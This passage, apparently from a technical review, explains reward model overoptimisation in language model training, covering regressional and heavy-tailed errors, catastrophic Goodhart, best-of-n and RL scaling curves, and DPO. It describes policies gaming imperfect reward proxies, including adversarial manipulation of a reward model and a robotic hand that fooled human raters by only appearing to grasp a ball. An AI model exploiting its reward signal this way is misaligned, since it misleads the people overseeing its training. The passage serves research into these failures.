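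A real reward model does not hold a separate score for each answer, so an accident in the labels also affects other answers with similar features. In the simple version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the score is a weighted sum $\eta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Fitting gives estimated weights $\hat\eta$ instead of the ideal weights $\eta^\star$, so the error on any answer is

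$$(\hat\eta-\eta^\star)\cdot\phi(x,y).$$

This error depends only on the text. It typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many.

Suppose people don't care about exclamation marks, but the answers they preferred in the sample happened to contain slightly more of them, so the fitted model adds 0.05 points for each. The effect on an answer with one or two marks is too small to notice. An answer with 100 marks gains 5 points, enough for the model to predict that 99% of people would prefer it to an otherwise equal answer with none.

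During live decoding, noise in the recordings can average out over repeated trials. But the classifier is trained on a finite set of recordings, and repeating trials does not correct a decision boundary that training put in the wrong place.

### Choosing the best of 100

Picking the answer with the highest proxy reward favours answers with large positive errors. An answer's proxy reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is its true reward and $X$ is the decoder's error. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A developer draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest $U$.

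The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. $U$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the winner's expected proxy reward is $2.51\times\sqrt2\approx3.55$. Since $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution and contribute to $U$ in the same way, half of this comes from each. The winner's expected true reward and expected error are therefore both 1.77, even though the average error over all 100 answers is zero.

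When the two variances differ, the expected true reward of an answer with proxy reward $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\mu_V+(u-\mu_V-\mu_X)\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the means and variances. This is a *shrinkage formula*, because it pulls an extreme score back towards the average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove it for normal errors. They also show that it holds approximately for any error confined to a small enough range, as long as the true reward is normal.

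Averaging 25 independent readings of each answer cuts the error variance from 1 to 1/25. The winner's expected true reward then rises to $2.51/\sqrt{1.04}\approx2.46$, close to the 2.51 that perfect measurement would give. The same reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so averaging 25 of its scores leaves the winner's expected true reward at 1.77.

| Answers drawn | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true reward | True reward with 25 fresh readings |
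|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.18 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.78 |

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, an option chosen for its high estimate usually turns out worse than estimated. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls the effect *regressional Goodhart*, one of four ways a measure can fail once people optimise it. The name refers to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest of the four to beat, using Bayes' rule.

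When true reward and error are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the shrinkage formula. If the error variance is the same for all answers, the formula shrinks every score by the same factor, which corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change the choice. It can change the choice when the decoder is more reliable on some answers than on others. With a true-reward variance of 1, an answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true reward of 1.5. An answer that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true reward of 2, so it is the better choice.

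### Why independent normal noise never lowers the true reward

In the table, the winner's true reward falls further and further behind its proxy reward, but it keeps rising. This doesn't depend on the true reward being normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that if the error is normal with variance $\sigma_X^2$ and independent of a bounded true reward, then

$$\frac{d}{du}\,\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V\mid U=u)}{\sigma_X^2}.$$

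A variance cannot be negative, so a higher proxy reward never means a lower expected true reward. They prove the same for every independent error with a *log-concave* density, one whose logarithm never curves upwards. These include the normal, uniform and Laplace distributions, the last of which has a sharp peak and exponential tails.

For best-of-n, the expected true reward depends on the scores only through their ranks. If $Q(q)$ is the average true reward of answers at quantile $q$ of the proxy reward, where $q=0.99$ means that 99% of answers score lower, then the winner's expected true reward is

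$$\int_0^1 Q(q)\,n\,q^{\,n-1}\,dq.$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $n\,q^{n-1}$ moves almost all the weight to the top of the scale. With 64 draws, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of answers. True reward can fall as $n$ rises only if $Q$ decreases somewhere, and a decrease near the top has no visible effect until $n$ is large. Decoder errors that affect only the top 0.1% of answers can change the result of best-of-10 by at most 1% of the range of true rewards, but they can change the result of best-of-1,000 by up to 63%.

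Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in their experiments and concluded that regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise could not fully explain the fall. It had to come from a different distribution of errors or another kind of Goodhart effect.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Formally, $e^{ax}\,P(X>x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $a>0$. A Pareto distribution with $P(X>x)=x^{-3}$ for $x\geq1$ is heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

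If errors are light-tailed, a very high score usually comes from a good answer with a fairly large error, because a bad answer would need an even larger error, which is far less likely. If errors are heavy-tailed, the error can account for almost the whole score. Suppose half of all answers are good (true reward 1) and half are bad (true reward 0), and the error is independent of whether the answer is good. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer with a given score is good.

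| Error distribution | Score 2.3 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 86% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace with scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy-tailed) | 76% | 60% | 51% |

These rows match the three cases in a theorem by Gui and colleagues for bounded true rewards. As the score rises, the expected true reward approaches its maximum with normal errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average for a randomly picked answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

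Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether keeping a policy close to its reference policy prevents this. Suppose that the proxy reward of the reference policy's answers is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean. They prove that for any target $M$, however high, and any $\varepsilon>0$, however small, there is a policy $\pi$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]>M \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})<\varepsilon.$$

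The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of answers that score above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Those answers score at least $t$, so the average proxy reward rises by about $c$ or more. The divergence this costs is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/P(U>t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the cost falls to zero as $t$ rises.

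For the Pareto distribution with $c=10$ and $t=1{,}000$, the new policy gives an answer above the threshold 1% of the time, compared with once in a billion for the reference policy. Its average proxy reward is 15 points higher, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, it gives an answer above the threshold once in 100,000 times, and the same 15-point gain requires a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, a gain of 10 points would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

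The policy's true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if $V$ is light-tailed, its average under $\pi$ approaches its average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the divergence goes to zero. So there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward that are no better than the reference policy, which the paper calls *catastrophic Goodhart*. The proof does not assume that error and true reward are independent, but it shows only that such policies exist. Training may instead arrive at a policy with a larger divergence and a higher true reward.

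They found the same split in a model of optimisation without a KL divergence, which keeps every answer whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold $t$. If $X$ and $V$ are independent, $X$ is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\geq t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

In the limit, selection then does no better than picking at random, because the tail of $X$ is so flat that, when $t$ is large, the error needed to reach $t$ is about as likely for a bad answer as for a good one. If instead the tail of $X$ falls faster than any exponential and $V$ has no upper bound, the limit is infinite.

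There is a matching positive theorem for training with a KL penalty. If $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed and $V$ has no upper bound, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight $\tau$ approaches zero. The reason is easiest to see when all the averages involved are finite. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

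$$e^{U/\tau}=e^{V/\tau}\,e^{X/\tau},$$

and with independence the factor $e^{X/\tau}$ does not affect the distribution of $V$. The error does still use up divergence. With standard normal $V$ and $X$, a policy that has moved 8 nats from the reference policy has an average true reward of 2.83, whereas with no error it would have reached 4.

### Are reward models' errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. So did the OpenAssistant model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

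Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the paper also used a search algorithm to find token sequences with high Starling scores. These sequences were so improbable under the Llama model that a policy using the best of them 1% of the time would have diverged from that model by more than 13 nats, for a gain of less than 0.03 points. In the theorem, by contrast, a policy can gain a lot while diverging very little. The paper concludes that both models' scores are consistent with light tails.

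That conclusion concerns the whole score, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. A sample can also be too small to reveal a heavy tail. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, when errors followed Student's $t$ distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward peaked and then fell within 512 draws at every level of correlation they tried. The distribution is also heavy-tailed with 30 degrees of freedom, but in that case the true reward was still rising at 512 draws.

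Later work has not settled the matter. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of a reward model's scores separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers to each, and reports tails ranging from light to heavy. But it scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and it uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. A bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed in the sense used by Kwa and colleagues.

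Scores alone may also be the wrong test. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where drawing fewer answers would improve the result, across 13 reward models and five tasks. The spread of the highest scores predicted this no better than chance, while ordinary ranking accuracy and the average true reward of the highest-scoring answers both predicted it well. Those two measures compare the scores with the correct labels.

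Independent light-tailed errors would not produce the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured, so if the light-tailed finding is right, the fall must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the errors are not independent of the true reward. They also acknowledge that a better search might have found heavy tails, or that the private reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

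### Errors that depend on the true reward

A simple correlation is not enough to make the true reward rise and then fall. If $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal with covariance $c$, then $\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]$ is a straight line with slope

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+c}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2+2c}.$$

If $c$ is below $-\sigma_V^2$, the slope is negative and the true reward falls from the start; otherwise the true reward never falls. A decoder with a negative slope would tend to score worse answers higher even in an ordinary test, so its developers would probably notice.

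Uneven noise is harder to notice. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward $V$ is standard normal. The decoder scores an answer exactly if its true reward is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 if it lies in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet about 97% of the answers that score above 3 come from the noisy range and had a large positive error, since only about one answer in 740 has a true reward above 3. Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average true reward of the selected answers from about 0.74 to about 0.34. At much higher thresholds the average rises again, but only towards 1, the top of the noisy range, whereas without the errors it would grow without limit.

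Best-of-n selection can do worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues prove that if the noise is normally distributed but its size depends on a bounded true reward, the selected answer's true reward approaches the level at which the noise is largest. If the decoder is noisiest on the worst answers, a long enough search returns the worst answers. In their simulations of this case, best-of-n fell below random selection in the most extreme setting, and one failing decoder still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

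Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the decline begins for tasks with right and wrong answers. Suppose that correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The best of $n$ normal scores lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

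$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With $\mu_c-\mu_w=1$, $\sigma_c=1$ and $\sigma_w=1.4$, this happens at around 23 draws. With $\sigma_w=1.2$ it takes about 270,000 draws, so a small difference in spread can determine whether a developer ever sees the problem.

The conditions for a decline seem to be common. Yano and colleagues used six reward models that rank highly on a recent benchmark to score answers to a large set of maths and programming problems, with 10,000 answers per problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some combinations of task and model, best-of-n accuracy peaked and then declined as n increased.

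Gui and colleagues found fewer failures, though they drew only 32 answers per problem. In 59 of their 65 combinations of reward model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, extra draws lowered accuracy from the start, by 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points respectively at 32 draws.

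In those last three cases, the errors must have depended on whether the program was correct. If a good and a bad program received independent errors from the same distribution, the good one would score higher at least half the time, whatever the distribution's tails, so choosing the better-scoring of two programs couldn't be worse than picking one at random. The study does not identify which program features caused the reward models' errors, and the risk varied with the model that wrote the programs.

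### Behaviour outside the training data

The errors considered so far can affect answers the reference policy already gives. Training can also lead a policy to write answers unlike any the decoder's developers collected, and an error that was negligible on the training data can become very large on those answers.

Gao and colleagues use the length of answers as an example. Suppose that the true reward of an answer of $L$ thousand words is $2L-L^2$, so that 1,000 words is ideal, but that no answer in the training data is longer than 500 words. Longer answers are always better in that range. A straight line fitted to answers spread evenly over it, $0.04+1.5L$, is never wrong by more than about 0.04 there and ranks every pair of test answers correctly.

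A policy trained with this line as its reward writes longer and longer answers. The true reward rises until the answers reach 1,000 words, then falls. At 3,000 words the proxy reward is 4.5 and the true reward is −3. More labels for answers of up to 500 words would not prevent this, because they would only make the estimate of the same line more precise.

Liu and colleagues describe the general problem as a change of distribution, because the optimised policy no longer writes the kind of answers on which developers fitted and tested the decoder. Best-of-n is less exposed to this change than reinforcement learning, because it can only choose among answers that the reference policy produces. But 10,000 draws will include answers too rare to appear in the decoder's training data.

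An unfamiliar input format may be enough to make accuracy fall as a reward model chooses among more answers. Gui and colleagues had two reward models choose among up to 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model received the question and answer in the usual chat format, accuracy did not decline significantly as the number of answers rose. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at four answers and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Accuracy did not decline significantly when the researchers kept the chat format but masked the question, so the missing question was not the whole cause. The other model, from the Skywork series, showed no decline even when it received only the answers.

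### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues applied all four of the kinds that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish to reward models.

| Kind | How optimisation goes wrong | Example with a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It selects for error as well as for true reward | The best of 100 answers with normal noise |
| Extremal | It reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and true reward breaks down | Answers of 3,000 words |
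| Causal | It increases a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it | Padding, if good answers are longer only because they contain more information |
| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the proxy | Answers written in order to mislead the decoder |

Heavy-tailed and uneven errors do not fit neatly into one row. Independent heavy-tailed noise is regressional by definition, since it only makes the correlation between proxy and true reward imperfect, but it can undo all the gains from optimisation. Uneven noise resembles the extremal kind, because the proxy is informative for most answers and misleading for the highest-scoring ones, but it can cause harm even when no answer comes from outside the training data.

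The causal kind can be hard to tell from the regressional kind in a graph of rewards, because in both the true reward rises by less than the proxy reward. The remedies differ. Fresh readings average out random noise, but if people themselves treat length as a sign of quality, more readings from them will reward padding again. To find this error, developers would have to vary an answer's length while keeping its information the same.

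In 2022, Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in true reward mainly to extremal effects. They did not expect adversarial effects because their models were too weak to plan an adversarial strategy, and they warned that the regular curves they had measured might not hold for a policy that could plan one.

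## Measurements of over-optimisation in language models

*Over-optimisation* is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall as the proxy reward rises. Finding that point requires the true reward of many answers at many stages of training, and collecting that many human judgements is too expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold reward model in place of people, and most later measurements follow the same design.

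### The 2022 experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and used the other 10,000 as a test set. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters.

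The average gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and out of 100 it scored highest an answer that described a tornado. The proxy gave the tornado answer a higher score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model gave it a lower one (−0.34 against 0.48).

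The team described the average gold reward with two formulas. If $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ is the distance from the reference policy, whose own average gold reward counts as zero, then

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-n and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises, and $\beta$ sets how strongly its curve bends down.

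Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying out curves rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, or 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws, or 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near $d=0$, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

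The square root now has a theoretical explanation. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that if the reward of the reference policy's answers has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, no policy can gain more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, whatever the training algorithm. A reward that rises linearly with $d$ therefore rises as fast as the bound allows, up to a constant factor. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) sharpens this result for the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty. That policy's gain depends on both the usual divergence and the divergence in the other direction, from the reference policy to the trained one.

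The rise and fall has since appeared with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria for marking an answer. In a run on medical questions, the gold score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so

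$$d^\star=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^\star=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so

$$d^\star=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}, \qquad R^\star=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

As an illustration, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$ for reinforcement learning. These are made-up values, not fitted ones.

| KL divergence | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
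|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 nats | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 10 nats | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| 16 nats | 0.00 | 1.29 |

Best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or about 147 draws. At 60,000 draws it has lost a third of its gain, and it would lose all of it at about 24 million. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 at 55 nats and returns to zero at about 400 nats.

In Gao and colleagues' measurements, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, but it reached a higher gold reward. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the result of the last one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with $\log n$. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimisation between methods. When they plotted gold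 reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the true reward in best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Gui and colleagues observed an immediate fall in their experiments, where some reward models made programming answers worse from the second draw onwards.

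### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted all proxy sizes, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent of the formula for the peak, a small change in it can have a large effect. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 roughly doubles the peak gold reward, from 1.48 to 3.01.

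The size of the proxy reward model still matters in current models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using reward models that state in words which of two stories is better. A 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes rated the results on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and reward models that answered without reasoning first, reward models larger than the policy gave better results: the best gold rating was 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter reward model, 1549 with an 8-billion one and 1719 with a 14-billion one.

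In the 2022 experiment, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance, whatever their size. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

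Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. Later results, including the low correlations that Shang and colleagues measured, suggest that test performance is a poor guide to how well a proxy withstands optimisation. Raychev and colleagues found that reward models trained to reason before answering were more accurate on fixed comparisons at every size, but policies trained against them reached a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Extra training raised one reasoning model's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it a worse source of reward. In one run with a reasoning reward model, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the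 final policy.

These rankings depend on the gold model, which also answered without reasoning and may share preferences with the reward models that came out ahead. When the team asked a different language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the gold model's favourite in 42 of them, which is not clearly different from chance.

Policy size made less difference in the 2022 experiments. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. In the story-writing experiments with reasoning reward models, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of the run. The two findings may be compatible, since a larger policy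 could reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

In the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward for a given divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect was like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on training settings. Too strong a penalty can have the effect of stopping too early. Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty's strength fifty-fold, and the weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating.

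The 2022 formula also predicts the effect of collecting new labels during training. If developers divide a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new proxy for each, the final gold reward should be $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single proxy, provided that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds. In the example, four rounds over the distance to the original peak would add about 2 points. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most variants the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

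### What a gold model cannot show about people

These experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct, so they measure only the gap between the proxy and the labels. Gao and colleagues point to a further gap between the labels and what people want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball, and the people watching rewarded it. A gold model trained on those people's choices would also have given the trick a high score, and the experiment would have recorded an increase in true reward.

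The riddle shows the same limitation on a small scale. The best of 30,000 answers was a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, because both are language models trained in similar ways, and shared mistakes would make over-optimisation look smaller than it is.

People are also less consistent than a gold model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies on choices by paid crowdworkers and had people compare the policies' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The policies' win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued. When GPT-4, using a single prompt, both supplied the labels and judged the answers, the win rate did not fall within the range tested.

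GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did (65% against 66%), so low agreement with people does not explain the difference. But a single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 labels only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. The fall returned when the researchers replaced the single prompt with 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of their training labels at random. It was strongest with both changes, though random flips alone also seemed to produce it.

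### Methods without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on recorded choices. The best known is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, and solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

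where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO inserts this expression into the formula and changes the policy until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The policy therefore contains its own decoder, and an answer's implicit proxy reward depends on how much more probable training has made it.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that with these methods, too, quality first rose with divergence and then fell. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. With weak penalties, most models performed best after only a quarter of the training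 data.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the type of curve used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data do not favour either 2022 formula.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less affected and showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of policy size, but in direct methods the policy is also the decoder, so a larger policy means a larger decoder. As with separate reward models, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy.

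The cause differs somewhat from that in reward-model training, where the policy writes new answers and the proxy scores them wrongly. Direct methods train only on a fixed set of answers, and their objective barely constrains any others. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference policy. One annotator preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody rated the third. DPO's objective depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two answers, so a policy that gives each of those answers 50% scores as well as one that gives them 1% each and the unrated answer 98%. In a small simulation by Rafailov and colleagues, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

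Later variants have the same problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) compared its method with several earlier ones under a weak penalty. All but one of the earlier methods over-optimised, with performance peaking after 30 to 40% of the training data.

### A law joining data and divergence

The 2022 study could not say cleanly how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for it. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the most true reward that a policy can gain grows roughly as

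$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

The law comes from a simplified model in which every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, so comparisons made for one prompt help more with others when $p$ is larger. Given the comparisons, the policy picks a relevant answer. Two separate arguments put an upper bound on its gain over the reference policy.

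The KL budget gives one limit. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the true reward $R$ of its answer is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. By a standard inequality, a policy within $K$ nats of it can raise the average of $t(R-\mu)$ to at most $K+t^2\sigma^2/2$, for any $t>0$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\text{gain}\;\leq\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

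The data give the other limit, which holds however large the KL budget is. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and on average only a share $p$ of those are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can't do better than the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, and the expected maximum of that many draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean. Together,

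$$\text{gain}\;\leq\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the data limit is $3.26\sigma$ for 10,000 comparisons and $3.90\sigma$ for 100,000, so ten times as much data raises it by only a fifth.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this bound. With $M$ comparisons, developers can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and rank them all, which lets the policy pick the best relevant one. When $M$ is large, the resulting gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound.

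A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Choosing among 8,192 answers corresponds to about 8 nats. The researchers recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any number of answers.

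They fitted several curves to these peaks, each with two free constants. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The first two are hard to tell apart because $\sqrt{\log M}$ only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over so short a range it is almost a straight line in $\log M$. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$. These fits are strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact form of the curve.

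The results were similar when the team reweighted the same 8,192 answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gold rewards were not quite normally distributed, but the fit was still good.

The theorem limits the gain but doesn't imply that the gold reward will eventually fall. If the proxy gave each answer its expected true reward given all the comparisons, as the shrinkage formula does for normal errors, the average proxy and gold rewards would be equal for every policy. Raising the KL budget past the data limit would then bring no further gain, but it would do no harm. Trained proxies are not that well calibrated, so a policy that goes past the limit can lose what it has gained.

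### Whether noisy labels change the law

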